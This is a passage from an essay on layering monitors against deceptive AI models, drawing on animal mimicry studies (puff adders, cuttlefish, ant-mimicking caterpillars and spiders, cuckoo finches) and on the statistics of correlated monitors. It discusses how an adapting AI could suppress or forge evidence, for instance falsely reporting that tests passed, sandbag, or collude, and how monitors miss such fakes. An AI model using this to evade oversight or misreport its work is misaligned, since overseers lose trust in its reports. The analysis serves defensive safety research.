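| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; perhaps Scientist AI |
| Strong deceptive tendencies emerge early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering; perhaps iterated amplification |
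| AI models collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; perhaps iterated amplification and Scientist AI |
| Narrow training causes misbehaviour in many other areas | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Checking work isn't much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly elsewhere | All except Scientist AI |

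(Some of the "perhaps" entries reflect an inconsistency. Dung and Mai's text treats iterated amplification as prone to deception and collusion, for example, while their summary grid clears it of both.)

The three easy techniques share five of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai say this is because all three adjust an AI model that has already learned most of its abilities from text, and rely on someone being able to recognise good work. A developer who combined them would have three layers with many of the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai cite some experimental support for this worry from 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues, in which human feedback, training on well-behaved examples and training on deliberately difficult cases together failed to remove a planted fault that appeared only in response to a particular trigger.

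Debate and representation engineering overlap much less, and Dung and Mai think the pair could cover almost every condition in the list. This is encouraging for combining probes with other monitors, because representation engineering also works on activations. But representation engineering's two weaknesses are early deception and bad generalisation, and an adapting mimic would exploit both. Dung and Mai also warn that combining representation engineering with training might teach an AI model to deceive more effectively.

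Two techniques can also be prone to failure under the same condition without missing the same AI models. Dung and Mai call a technique prone to a condition if it has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, so two techniques might each fail on a tenth of deceptive models but never on the same ones. The comparison makes the second premise plausible for safeguards that work alike, but doesn't settle whether it holds for safeguards that work differently.

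### Selecting for good test results

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) tested the selection part of the argument with simulated populations of AI models. Each model is just a collection of "beliefs". Each belief has an alignment signal *a* (how good it looks on a test) and a true value *v* (how much good it does in the world). A belief is deceptive if *a* is positive and *v* is negative.

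In each generation, the models take a test. Each question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score F is the average alignment signal of the beliefs activated, with more weight on those that respond more strongly. The chance that model *i* becomes a parent of the next generation is

pᵢ = e^(βFᵢ) / (e^(βF₁) + e^(βF₂) + … + e^(βFₖ))

where β sets how much test scores matter. At β = 0 every model is equally likely to reproduce. At β = 15, a model that scores 0.1 higher than another is about four and a half times as likely to be copied. The real counterpart is a company that builds its next AI model with the data, design or weights of whichever one tested well.

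The true value *v* has no effect on reproduction except through its correlation with *a*, written ρ. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

which gives 25% if the test is worthless (ρ = 0), about 10% if it is good (ρ = 0.8), and none if it is perfect (ρ = 1). Eicher ran each setting 50 times. With the worthless test, selection raised the deceptive share from 25% to an average of about 35%. With the perfect test it stayed at zero. The final test scores hardly differed, averaging between 0.39 and 0.43 over the whole range of ρ. An evaluator who looked only at scores couldn't have told the good populations from the bad ones.

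In a second version, beliefs came from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. The benign and deceptive clusters had the same average alignment signal, so the test removed neutral beliefs but couldn't tell the other two apart. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs at the start, 31.8% of beliefs were deceptive at the end. That comparison probably overstates the rise, because the neutral cluster's average value is only just above zero and some of its beliefs would have counted as deceptive from the start. When the deceptive cluster supplied half the beliefs, the final share was 55.3%, a much smaller increase.

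Neither version let new beliefs enter the population, so selection could only choose among existing ones. Eicher then added mutation, which swaps some inherited beliefs for others from the full pool. This raised the average score at β = 15 from about 0.70 to 0.96. Average true value stayed slightly negative, falling from −0.058 at β = 1 to −0.083 at β = 15 as selection got stronger. The result illustrates the search argument, because selection needs a supply of new variants before it can exploit the test thoroughly.

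Eicher also let the evaluators respond. When they rewrote the test to target common deceptive beliefs, average true value fell. When they gradually improved ρ instead, the deceptive share fell by 4.4 percentage points, but scores fell too. Only a combination of new questions, improving evaluators and mutation cut deception, by 8.7 points, and raised true value without lowering scores. Eicher didn't test these three changes in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all of them were necessary.

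The simulation supports the first and third premises but assumes the second, because it supplies the deceptive beliefs in advance. All its evaluators also judge by the same standard. A developer with several kinds of monitor would have evaluators with different criteria, which Eicher lists as future work. The evidence that an adapting mimic can get past several different receivers, or several senses of one receiver, has to come from animals.

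### A snake that dogs can't smell

The puff adder, *Bitis arietans*, is a large African viper that hunts by lying still until prey comes close. Its patterned skin makes it hard to see, but staying in one place for a long time should make it easy to smell, and at least 15 of its 42 known predators hunt mainly by scent. Even so, researchers who radio-tracked wild puff adders noticed that mongooses and members of the dog family often failed to find them.

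In *An ambusher's arsenal*, Miller, Maritz and colleagues (2015) tested this with four pet dogs. They left cotton cloths against snakes for 40 minutes, let a dog smell one, and asked it to find the matching scent among six jars. One jar held the snake's scent, three held cloths from its surroundings (nearby plants or its cleaned tank), and two held unscented cloths. The handler didn't know which jar was which. A dog that guessed would be right about 16.6% of the time.

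The dogs chose correctly more than 80% of the time for each of five snake species that actively search for food, but only 16% of the time for wild puff adders and 6% for captive ones. Neither puff adder result differed statistically from guessing. The same dogs found shed puff adder skin 84% of the time, so they could recognise the animal's scent when there was enough of it.

Five meerkats did a similar test in which they could mark more than one of six tubes. In 50 trials with a house snake, they marked the snake's scent 49 times and the scent of its surroundings four times. With puff adders they marked the snake 49 times and the surroundings 47 times. Their detection rate for puff adders was therefore 98%, which alone would make them look like excellent monitors, but their false-alarm rate was 94%.

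Miller and colleagues think it unlikely that the adder copies the smell of its surroundings, because captive and wild snakes were equally hard to find in very different places. They suggest instead that the snake gives off less scent because its metabolism is slow, though they didn't measure metabolism or analyse the chemicals.

Puff adders don't conceal their scent completely. Their shed skin and droppings smell, and the researchers noticed that wild puff adders typically left both in the same place before moving on. Newborns smell too. In *When to shed?*, Wagner, Miller and colleagues (2023) gave six dogs the scent of 20 newborn puff adders. The dogs were right 89% of the time before the snakes first shed their skin, 57% just afterwards, and 32% two weeks later. Most snakes in their sample first shed 5 to 17 days after birth, but puff adders do it within hours. A predator that searched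 before the first shed, or looked for shed skin and droppings, would have a much better chance of detecting the snakes.

The experiment measured only smell, with the visual camouflage taken for granted, so it doesn't show how often a predator that used both sight and smell would miss the snake.

### Holding still in the electric dark

Sharks can find prey by the weak electric fields that animals give off in seawater. The common cuttlefish, *Sepia officinalis*, can change its colour and texture to match the seabed, but this does not hide its electric field.

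Bedore, Kajiura and Johnsen (2015), in *Freezing behaviour facilitates bioelectric crypsis in cuttlefish faced with predation risk*, played videos of an approaching predator to captive cuttlefish while an electrode recorded the voltage beside them. The animals froze in 32 of 34 trials. They flattened themselves, breathed more slowly, and often used their arms or other tissue to cover the body openings through which their electric field escapes. The voltage near an opening averaged about 15 microvolts at rest and 6 when the opening was covered. The cuttlefish covered their openings almost only for images of fish, rather than images of a crab.

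The researchers then used electrodes to imitate the electric fields of cuttlefish in front of 16 sharks of two species. The sharks tried to bite in 62% of encounters with the field of a resting cuttlefish, 30% with that of one that had frozen in place, and 94% with that of one that was fleeing.

This is a partial success, since nearly a third of encounters with the "frozen" field still drew a bite. Bedore and colleagues also didn't test whether visual and electrical concealment work together, and they doubt that sharks rely much on sight at such close range. But holding still makes the camouflage harder to break, weakens the electric field, and may reduce the chemicals that drift away from the animal. The cuttlefish can therefore improve several disguises with one action, whereas the joint-constraint argument relies on improvements to one disguise spoiling another.

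*Survival of the Stillest* (Kempster, Hart and Collin, 2013) reports a similar response in bamboo shark embryos, which stopped moving their gills when they sensed an electric field like a predator's.

### Caterpillars that sound like queens

Caterpillars of the butterfly genus *Phengaris*, which much of the literature still calls *Maculinea*, have to fool ants at very close quarters. They first feed on plants, then drop to the ground, where *Myrmica* ants pick them up and carry them to the nest. The caterpillars spend the next 11 to 23 months there. Some species eat the ants' young, while others, the "cuckoo" species, get worker ants to feed them.

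Ants recognise each other largely by scent, and the caterpillars imitate the chemicals on their hosts' bodies. Nash, Als and colleagues found in *A mosaic of chemical coevolution in a large blue butterfly* that *M. alcon* exploited ant colonies more easily the closer its surface chemistry was to theirs. So even an imperfect copy helps the caterpillar, and a slightly better one helps more. This matters for the search argument because selection can then improve the disguise in small steps, without needing one caterpillar to get everything right by chance.

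The caterpillars imitate sounds too. *Queen Ants Make Distinctive Sounds* (Barbero, Bonelli and Balletto, 2009) reported that queens of one ant species make sounds that draw extra attention from workers, and that *M. rebeli* caterpillars and pupae sound more like queens than like workers. *Variation in Butterfly Larval Acoustics* (Sala, Casacci and colleagues, 2014) compared a cuckoo species, *M. alcon*, with *M. teleius*, which uses the same host ant but eats its young.

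Sala and colleagues recorded queens, workers and caterpillars, and used four features of each recording to measure the distance between sounds. The sounds of nest-dwelling *M. alcon* caterpillars were an average of 1.46 from those of queens and 2.92 from those of workers. The caterpillars sounded more like queens than the workers did. The researchers also put ten worker ants in a box with two small speakers under a thin layer of soil and counted how often the ants approached, touched, guarded or dug at each one. Over 81 playbacks with ants from nine colonies, workers responded about as strongly to recordings of these caterpillars as to recordings of queens, with no statistically significant difference. No ant attacked a speaker or showed alarm.

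The two species use sound at different times. *M. teleius* drew the stronger response before the ants adopted it, and *M. alcon* did afterwards. Sala and colleagues suggest that *M. teleius* uses sound to compensate for a less effective scent while the ants decide whether to adopt it, which can take hours. If so, a good disguise in one sense can make up for a weak one in another. The playbacks can't confirm this because they presented sound without scent.

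The disguise fits one host closely. *M. rebeli* caterpillars from Spain and south-east Poland look identical, but *Mimetic host shifts in an endangered social parasite of ants* reports that they live with different ant species and that all of them die in nests of each other's hosts. The ants can also adapt. Nash and colleagues found geographic patterns in the chemistry that point to a continuing arms race between *M. alcon* and one of its two hosts.

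### What these animals have in common

In all three cases, it matters greatly to the mimic whether the receivers are fooled. In the population of puff adders that Miller and colleagues followed, only about 43–63% survived each year, and predators killed many of the rest. Caterpillars that ants reject have nowhere else to go. Even a small improvement in the disguise would therefore have spread, and such improvements had a great many generations to accumulate.

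The mimics can also change the trait that gives them away and still keep what they gain from the deception. An adder with little scent can still bite, and a caterpillar that sounds like a queen can still eat. The poisonous toads could not do this when the bats tasted them. The pessimist's second premise is therefore most likely to hold for monitors that detect by-products of harm, and least likely for those that measure the harm itself.

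The adder and the cuttlefish also both hide by doing very little. The five snake species that the dogs found easily are all active hunters, including the night adder, which is in the same family as the puff adder. An AI agent that withholds effort or waits for a better opportunity may likewise leave little evidence, while one that has to copy files or alter a system probably leaves more.

### Suppressing a trace and forging one

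The adder and the cuttlefish suppress a trace, while the caterpillars forge one. This is close to the difference between camouflage and mimicry, and Rubin and Kawahara (2023) make a similar distinction in *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions*. The coding agent could suppress a trace by writing nothing about the failed leap-year test, or forge one by writing that it reran all forty tests and they passed.

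A developer would need different defences against suppression and mimicry. Suppression works against a monitor that raises an alarm only when it finds evidence of guilt. The developer can instead require evidence of innocence, for example by refusing any report that doesn't come with a complete record of the test run. Ants do something like this when they check whether a newcomer smells like a member of the colony, and a creature with no scent might not pass. But this gives the mimic a reason to forge the record, so the developer then has to compare it with something the agent can't write, such as the output of an independent test run.

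The animal cases also suggest that suppressing a signal works better on unfamiliar receivers than forging one. A caterpillar whose forged scent fools one ant species is killed by another. The adder's lack of scent defeated pet dogs as well as meerkats, although pet dogs can have had little effect on how it evolved. If AI models are similar, a held-out monitor should do well against forgeries tailored to the monitors used in training. It might do badly against suppression unless it looks for something other than the trace those monitors look for, because that trace is gone.

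That is a guess from a handful of species. Rubin and Kawahara expect faithful copies to depend less on one receiver's peculiarities than sensory illusions do, which is a reason for caution. The caterpillars may be unusually specialised because each ant species has its own scent to match.

### How common is it?

One objection is that these animals are exceptional and that ordinary ones get caught. Some evidence supports this. Miller and colleagues say they were the first to show that a vertebrate hides its scent from predators that hunt by smell. Eight years later, Wagner and colleagues still described the puff adder as the only land vertebrate known to do so. Dogs can find at least some of the more than 330 species of viper, including the eastern diamondback rattlesnake. However, a dog trained to find snakes failed to locate any Gaboon adders, close relatives of the puff adder, so they may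 hide their scent too.

Concealment also seems to have drawbacks. The cuttlefish has to slow its breathing, which it can't do for long. The adder's method may depend on a slow, sedentary life that many predators couldn't sustain. *M. rebeli* caterpillars die if the wrong ant species takes them to its nest. Hiding its reasoning might similarly make an AI model worse at its work, but nobody can tell from these animals how much worse.

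The figures that point the other way are less impressive than they look. Barbero et al. and Sala et al. both put the number of species that live as social parasites of ants at about 10,000. This counts every species that cheats ants, not just those that imitate signals for two senses, and researchers have studied the sounds of only a few. One of these is *Paussus favieri*, a beetle that only distantly resembles *Maculinea*. According to *The Pied Piper*, it too exploits the differences between the sounds of queens and workers, so this trick has evolved at least twice.

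Researchers may also have missed cases. In *Scents and scentability*, Miller argues that few scentless animals are known partly because people believe metabolism always produces a smell, and partly because humans rely so much on sight. Biologists notice good camouflage more easily than a missing smell. On the other hand, they tend to publish on the mimics that succeed. Nobody has counted the lineages that predators wiped out before a second disguise evolved, or those that never began to evolve one.

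We have no good estimate of how often an evolving mimic gets past several senses. Even if it rarely happens in nature, there would be two possible explanations. Most combinations of checks may leave no gap, in which case the optimists are right. Or the gap may exist, but few species have happened on the first useful variation. The second explanation is much less reassuring for a developer, because training can produce a thousand new variants in an afternoon.

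## Whether predators and hosts use all the cues they have

Some receivers seem not to use all the evidence they have, though optimists and pessimists both assume that they do. Fringe-lipped bats, for example, ignored a robotic frog's ripples.

Biologists encountered the same issue when studying imperfect mimics. Many harmless hoverflies have a wasp's black and yellow coloring but not its narrow waist or long antennae, and people can easily tell them from wasps. A bird that avoids these hoverflies is passing up food. Either it can't see the difference or it sees it but doesn't act on it. A developer would want to know which problem a monitor has, because better sensors only help if the monitor can't detect the difference.

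### Insects that don't exist

Researchers used to be limited to mimics that exist in nature, but Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) made new ones for *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*. They photographed real flies and wasps from 36 angles, built 3D images, and blended the images in steps. A "75% wasp" was three-quarters of the way from a fly to the common wasp in shape, colour, pattern and size. One series started from a fly that looks nothing like a wasp, one from a moderately wasp-like hoverfly, and one from a hoverfly that mimics wasps well. The researchers then printed the insects in coloured plastic.

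They tested the insects on wild great tits in a wood in Cambridge. The birds learned to flip the lids off small dishes to look for mealworms. In training, a dish with a plain fly on its lid held a mealworm, and a dish with a wasp held nothing. On the first day, dishes with flies made up 47% of the first 15 that birds opened at each feeder. By the end of three weeks, they made up 88%.

The researchers then set out 49 dishes per feeder. The 17 wasp dishes were empty, and the other 32 held food and were topped with plain flies, hoverflies and blends. After about ten days of practice, the birds opened the wasp dishes significantly later than every other kind. They could even tell wasps from the 75% blends, the best of which look much more like a wasp to people than any living hoverfly does. The 75% blends still got some protection, because the birds opened them later than the less accurate ones.

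So great tits can see differences much finer than those between real hoverflies and wasps. But the conditions were very favourable, because the insects sat still, side by side, for weeks, and a bird lost only a moment by choosing wrongly. The results came from three feeders, where ten tagged birds and an unknown number of untagged ones did most of the feeding. Taylor and colleagues conclude that a wild bird that avoids poor mimics may lack the motivation more than the ability to tell them from wasps.

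Their next experiment added a second copied species, a solitary wasp that also stings. Some biologists had suggested that a mimic halfway between two dangerous species might benefit from resembling both. To test this, the researchers compared a half-and-half blend of the two wasps with an exaggerated common wasp, whose features they had shifted away from the solitary wasp's. Both were 50 units from the common wasp, but the blend was 50 units from the solitary wasp and the exaggerated one was 150. Over 5,987 presentations at six feeders, the blend got no extra protection, and only the distance to the nearest wasp mattered. This is mildly good news for developers, because it suggests that a fake report doesn't become safer by vaguely resembling several kinds of honest report. However, all these birds could meet both wasps. A halfway mimic might still do well if some predators knew only one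 species and some knew only the other.

The birds also became less choosy during this experiment, whereas they had become choosier during the first. Taylor and colleagues suspect that so many wasp-like insects made the task too difficult to be worth the effort.

Other predators did worse with the same kind of fakes. The researchers trained eight praying mantises, nine jumping spiders and 50 crab spiders to associate the printed wasp with a firm prod, then showed them the series that began with the plain fly. Mantises hesitated about as long before attacking a half-wasp as they did before a full wasp. Crab spiders also seemed to treat the two alike, though their results were less clear. Jumping spiders, which have much sharper sight, didn't treat a blend like a wasp until it was 75% wasp. Each group saw each kind of insect only about ten times, so the experiment could have missed moderate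 differences.

The great tits could tell every blend from a wasp, so a mantis working alongside them would have caught nothing that they missed.

### How one cue crowds out others

The great tits could have used any combination of colour, size, pattern and shape, and the experiment couldn't show which. Taylor and colleagues therefore varied the four separately and tested 30 newly hatched chicks. In training, the chicks saw only complete flies, which meant food, and complete wasps, which meant none. All four cues predicted the food perfectly, so a chick could have learned from any of them. The researchers then showed the chicks 31 mixtures, such as an insect with a wasp's colours and a fly's shape.

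The chicks opened every dish, so the researchers measured how long they hesitated. The median was 0.86 seconds for a fly and 1.28 seconds for a wasp. Wasp-like colour lengthened the hesitation most reliably. Size came next, even though the fly and the wasp differed by only 2 mm in length. Pattern and shape had little effect. (Twelve other chicks never learned to tell flies from wasps, and the researchers left them out.)

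When several cues predict the same thing, an animal learns mostly about the most noticeable, or salient, one and little about the others, which psychologists call overshadowing. Kazemi and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulus salience as an explanation for imperfect mimicry*, showed that the neglected cues needn't be hard to see. They gave blue tits artificial prey that varied in colour, pattern and shape. The birds could learn each trait when it was the only one that mattered, but they learned colour fastest. When all three were available, the birds avoided prey that had only the right colour about as much as they avoided perfect mimics. Prey with only the right pattern or shape were not protected.

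A standard model of learning, published by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner in 1972, shows how this can happen. An animal predicts danger by adding up what it has learned about each cue. After each encounter, it adjusts every cue according to the error in the total:

change in Vᵢ = sᵢ × (outcome − (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ))

Here Vᵢ is how strongly the animal associates cue i with danger, sᵢ is how salient the cue is, and the outcome is 1 for bad prey. Suppose that for a bird, colour has a salience of 0.4 and shape 0.1. After the first bad meal, colour stands at 0.4 and shape at 0.1. The total is 0.5, so the error has halved, and the second bad meal adds only 0.2 to colour and 0.05 to shape. The error keeps halving until, within a few more meals, learning has almost stopped, with colour near 0.8 and shape near 0.2. Shape alone would eventually have reached 1, but colour removed most of the error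 before the bird could learn much about shape. If the bird avoids anything that scores above 0.5, it will avoid a mimic that matches the bad prey only in colour and eat one that matches only in shape.

The same thing could happen to a developer who trains one classifier on the evidence from several monitors, because common training methods also adjust each weight according to the error that remains. Take two independent monitors with a d′ of 1.5 each. For weights w₁ and w₂, the combined separation is

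d′ = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²)

Equal weights give 2.12, which catches 42% of fakes at a 1% false-alarm rate. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 1.82, which catches about 31%. The loss is proportionally larger against a mimic that has learned to look perfectly honest to the first monitor. Equal weights catch about 10% of those fakes, while the unequal weights catch between 2% and 3%.

Wild birds also seem to rely more on colour than on shape. In *Field evidence for colour mimicry overshadowing morphological mimicry*, Corral-Lopez, Edo Varg and colleagues (2021) put out 1,920 replicas of a distasteful glasswing butterfly and of a damselfly that imitates it. The replicas had wings of transparent film and bodies of plasticine, which showed beak marks. Some had the butterfly's white, ultraviolet-reflecting wing patch, others had a white patch that didn't reflect ultraviolet, and the rest had no patch.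 Over four days at 64 sites in Colombia, wing colour affected the birds' attacks more than wing shape did. The evidence is weaker than the number of replicas suggests, because birds attacked no replicas at all in 255 of the 384 combinations of site and replica type. The replicas were also more conspicuous than real insects.

Ignoring a cue may be sensible. Rubin and Kawahara suggest that birds may pay less attention to pattern and shape because these cues are unreliable from different distances and angles. How much attention a cue gets also depends on what is at stake. *How cognitive biases select for imperfect mimicry* reports an experiment in which bumblebees visited artificial flowers. The bees ignored other cues when blue meant sugar, but not when it meant something unpleasant.

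Some receivers turn to a second cue when the first becomes unreliable. In *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*, birds rejected the most prey after tasting it when mimics made up 40% or 60% of the prey, and the least when mimics were rare or very common. Colour is least informative about what is inside when about half the prey are mimics, so the birds were checking more carefully when they most needed to. This is closer to how the optimists expect a receiver to behave, and a developer could copy it by running a more resource-intensive monitor whenever a lighter one gives an uncertain result.

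### Too many kinds to learn

A receiver can also neglect its best cue because it is too much work. Kikuchi, Dornhaus and colleagues (2019), in *Signal categorization by foraging animals depends on ecological diversity*, tested this with a computer game in which 45 student volunteers hunted coloured shapes. Players saw 36 prey at a time. In one version, shape always showed whether the prey was good, while colour was right only 78% of the time. Another version swapped the roles of shape and colour, so the results didn't depend on colour being easier to notice. The penalty for attacking bad prey was twice the reward for attacking good prey. Players could make up to 18 attacks while learning, then played a test round without feedback.

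When shape was the reliable trait and there were only two shapes, players relied on shape almost completely. A good shape multiplied the odds of an attack by about 29, and a good colour by only 1.3. With four shapes, players relied on shape less. With eight, they relied more on colour, though shape alone would still have given them a perfect score.

Players missed out on many points by taking that shortcut. If 18 of the 36 prey have the good colour, about 14 of them are good and 4 are bad. Attacking all 18 earns 14 − (2 × 4) = 6 points, while attacking the 18 good prey earns 18. But with only 18 attempts, a player can try each of the eight shapes about twice, so learning them all is difficult. When one good shape and one bad shape were much more common than the other six, players went back to using shape. They mostly attacked the common good shape and left the rest alone.

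Kikuchi and colleagues used people in place of predators. When the journal's reviewers asked them to justify this, they replied that similar games have given broadly similar results with people and animals, although people often learn faster. For AI monitoring, using people is an advantage, because people review some of the alarms. A reviewer who has to judge hundreds of kinds of coding task may well rely on a rough sign of honesty, such as whether the report sounds careful.

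Time pressure could have a similar effect. Chittka and Osorio (2007), in *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry*, propose that a predator in a hurry may avoid anything that looks roughly like a wasp, because a closer look would give the insect time to escape.

### Mistakes that nobody corrects

In the studies so far, the receivers had a fair chance to learn. In the great tit experiment, every mimic held a mealworm, and the birds eventually opened enough of them to learn this. Outside experiments, a predator that mistakes a mimic for something dangerous leaves it alone and never discovers the mistake. Sherratt and Peet-Paré's *The perfection of mimicry* (2017) builds on this with the information-limitation hypothesis, which holds that poor mimics survive because predators stop sampling them before learning the difference. Sharper eyesight wouldn't help these predators,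 because they have too few examples to learn from.

McLean and Herberstein tested the idea on Australian ant mimics in *Mimicry in motion and morphology*. They collected ants, ant-mimicking spiders and insects, and other small animals from the same places. They filmed 160 walks up a blank vertical board and traced the outlines of 304 bodies. They used a statistical classifier to sort the animals into ants, which a predator should avoid, and prey. They trained one version on all three groups and another without the mimics, so that it was like a predator that never risks attacking anything ant-like.

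| What the classifier read | Mimics in training? | Mimics recognised as prey | Ants mistaken for prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking path | Yes | 74% | 47% |
| Walking path | No | 56% | 3% |
| Outline from above | Yes | 99% | 7% |
| Outline from above | No | 85% | 0% |
| Outline from the side | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Outline from the side | No | 91% | 0% |

If ants stand for honest work, the last two columns are the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The classifier trained without mimics missed more mimics every time. This makes sense because ordinary spiders and beetles are so unlike ants that many boundaries would separate the two groups. Mimics fall in the gap between them, so a classifier needs examples of mimics to learn where the boundary should go.

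In the walking-path test, leaving the mimics out of training lowered the detection rate by 18 percentage points but also nearly eliminated false alarms. If the scores were bell-shaped with equal spread, d′ would be about 0.7 with mimics in training and about 2.1 without them, so the classifier trained without mimics would be better at telling them from ants. Part of that improvement probably isn't real, because McLean and Herberstein tested this classifier on the same ants it was trained on, which makes its 3% false-alarm rate look too good. They tested the other classifier on animals that weren't in its training data, and they didn't compare the two at the same false-alarm rate. The side outlines are clearer evidence, because there the detection rate fell from 100% to 91% with no change in false alarms.

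McLean and Herberstein also simulated how a predator might end up in this position. Their predator starts by attacking everything. Once it has met enough good and bad prey, it attacks only what its classifier labels as prey, and it updates the classifier only after an attack. It therefore learns from attacking an ant by mistake but not from avoiding a mimic by mistake, so it can go on avoiding mimics indefinitely. When mimics made up a third of all prey, the predator met enough of them early on to end up attacking more than 70% of them. When they made up 5%, it attacked only 58%.

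AI developers could create the same trap for themselves. Suppose staff investigate only the sessions that raise an alarm, then retrain the monitor on what they find. Each false alarm makes the retrained monitor less likely to flag that kind of work, but fakes that raised no alarm never appear in the new training data. The monitor would raise fewer alarms and seem to improve. Developers can escape the trap more easily than a predator can, because investigating a harmless session only takes time, while biting an ant hurts. They can check a random sample of the sessions that raised no alarm, though this takes a lot of work if fakes are rare. If one in 1,000 of those sessions hides a fake, staff have to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding one.

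Staged examples, such as role-play, don't fully solve the problem either. If role-play differs from real deception as much as an ordinary beetle differs from an ant mimic, a monitor trained on role-play will probably miss real cases it could have learned to catch. This is an inference from insects, and the drop in detection could be very different for AI.

McLean and Herberstein's data also bear on the argument that a mimic can't look right in every way at once. Ant-mimicking spiders might struggle to do so because spiders move their legs partly by hydraulic pressure from muscles in the head, and an ant-like narrow body limits how well they can jump. If a better shape meant a worse walk, or if a good walk made up for a poor shape, species that were good at one should tend to be poor at the other. The researchers found no such pattern among the 15 species for which they had both measurements.

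So the optimists can't cite these spiders as an example of joint constraint, but the test was weak. With only 15 species, the true correlation between walk and outline from above could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.7, so a moderate trade-off is still possible.

### Three hosts of one parasite

Cuckoo finches are African brood parasites that lay in the nests of several small warblers. Their chicks usually outcompete all the host's young, so hosts have a strong reason to use any clue available. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared three such hosts at one site in Zambia. In each nest, they swapped one of the host's eggs for an egg from another female of the same species, then waited to see whether the host threw it out. They measured the eggs' colour, brightness and markings based on what a bird can see, and combined ten measurements into a single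 distance between any two eggs.

| | Tawny-flanked prinia | Red-faced cisticola | Rattling cisticola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign eggs rejected | 63 of 125 | 33 of 59 | 23 of 37 |
| Average distance between females' eggs | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Roughly the smallest distance that led to rejection | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Traits that predicted rejection | Colour; size, spread and uniformity of markings | Colour, when the contrast of markings also differed | Colour and size of markings |
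| Estimated rejection of real cuckoo finch eggs | 49% | 52% | No known parasite at this site |

All three hosts used more than one cue, which supports the optimists. But each used a different set, so no single trait is the best for every bird to check. The measured traits explained only 26% to 44% of the variation in what the hosts rejected. The rest came from chance or something the researchers didn't measure.

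Hosts seem to use the cues that the parasite gets wrong. Cuckoo finch eggs in prinia nests differed from prinia eggs in one aspect of colour and three aspects of the markings, and prinias acted on those kinds of difference. The parasite's eggs differed from those of red-faced cisticolas in five measured ways, but the researchers found evidence for the use of only two. The cisticolas may have used others that a larger sample would have revealed.

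Red-faced cisticolas rejected eggs for much smaller differences than prinias did, yet the two hosts were about equally successful against real cuckoo finch eggs. Prinias can succeed without noticing small differences because their eggs vary so much from one female to the next that a parasite laying at random rarely gets a close match. A developer could use the same defence by making honest work harder to imitate. For example, if every genuine test run produced an unpredictable code, even a very simple monitor could detect a report with the wrong one.

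A host that looks only for the parasite's usual mistakes can miss unusual ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Contrasting effects of egg size and appearance on egg recognition and rejection*, put clay eggs in 404 nests of the Oriental reed warbler, a common host of the common cuckoo in China. Some eggs were the normal size, some half that volume, and some 67% larger. The warblers were no better at recognising the oddly sized eggs as foreign than the normal-sized ones. Real cuckoo eggs in the area are only about 13% larger than the warblers' own, so checking size would rarely have helped them in the past. Similarly, a monitor that learns from past fakes could miss an obvious flaw because no earlier fake had it.

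Li and colleagues also found that warblers sometimes recognised a foreign egg but failed to get rid of it. In the 76 nests they filmed, warblers pecked hard at the foreign egg in 85% but removed it or abandoned the nest in only 70%. Large eggs were particularly difficult to remove. Counting only the eggs that disappeared would therefore underestimate how often the birds noticed a foreign egg. Similarly, an AI monitor can detect a problem and raise an alarm when nobody is able to stop the agent.

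The best example of an unused cue is the fine, dark scribbling on prinia eggs, which cuckoo finch eggs lack. Dixit, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Combined measures of mimetic fidelity explain imperfect mimicry*, trained a classifier on 215 prinia eggs and 123 cuckoo finch eggs. It correctly identified 91% of the prinia eggs and 86% of the cuckoo finch eggs. The most useful measurement was the markings' squared perimeter divided by their area, which is high for scribbles. A round blotch of any size scores 4π, or about 12.6. A line 20 mm long and 0.5 mm wide has a perimeter of 41 mm and an area of 10 mm², so it scores about 168.

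Dixit and colleagues then tested whether prinias used the same clue. They painted five scribbles on each of 17 real cuckoo finch eggs, painted blotches on 14 others, and brushed 13 with plain water. If prinias were checking for scribbles, they should have rejected the scribbled eggs less often. They rejected 65% of them, compared with 57% of the blotched eggs and 62% of those brushed with water. The researchers suggest that prinias may be unable to see such thin lines, even though the classifier could detect them, because birds typically need much stronger contrast than people do.

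The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Researchers would need nearly 100 eggs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in rejections from 60% to 40%. AI developers can run the same kind of test on thousands of sessions in which an agent is known to have faked a result. They could replace each probe score with one from an honest session and count how many of the combined system's verdicts change. If hardly any do, the system isn't using the probe.

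## How independent the monitors of AI models are

Even a developer whose system uses every monitor may gain little, because the monitors may all miss the same fakes. The case for layering depends on the assumption that they mostly don't. Researchers have started to measure how much AI systems share their errors, but they have mostly studied models that grade text and rarely monitors that look for misbehaviour.

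### Counting correlated monitors

The effective number of monitors is how many fully independent monitors would carry as much information as the correlated ones in use. For n equally good monitors, where the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), it is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three monitors with a correlation of 0.5 count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent monitors. The relevant correlations are those among fakes and, separately, among honest sessions, for the same reason as with conditional independence.

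As with independent monitors, adding up the scores widens the gap between fakes and honest sessions from d to n × d. But the variance of the sum is now n from the monitors' own variation, plus ρ for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of monitors, which comes to n(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Dividing the gap by the square root of this variance gives

total d′ = d × √(effective number)

Three monitors that each have a d′ of 1.5, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, have a combined d′ of 1.5 × √1.5, or about 1.84. At a 1% false-alarm rate they catch about 31% of fakes, compared with 20% for one monitor and 61% for three independent ones. Adding more helps little, because the effective number of independent monitors approaches a limit of 1/ρ, or 2 here. Even infinitely many of these monitors would catch only about 42%.

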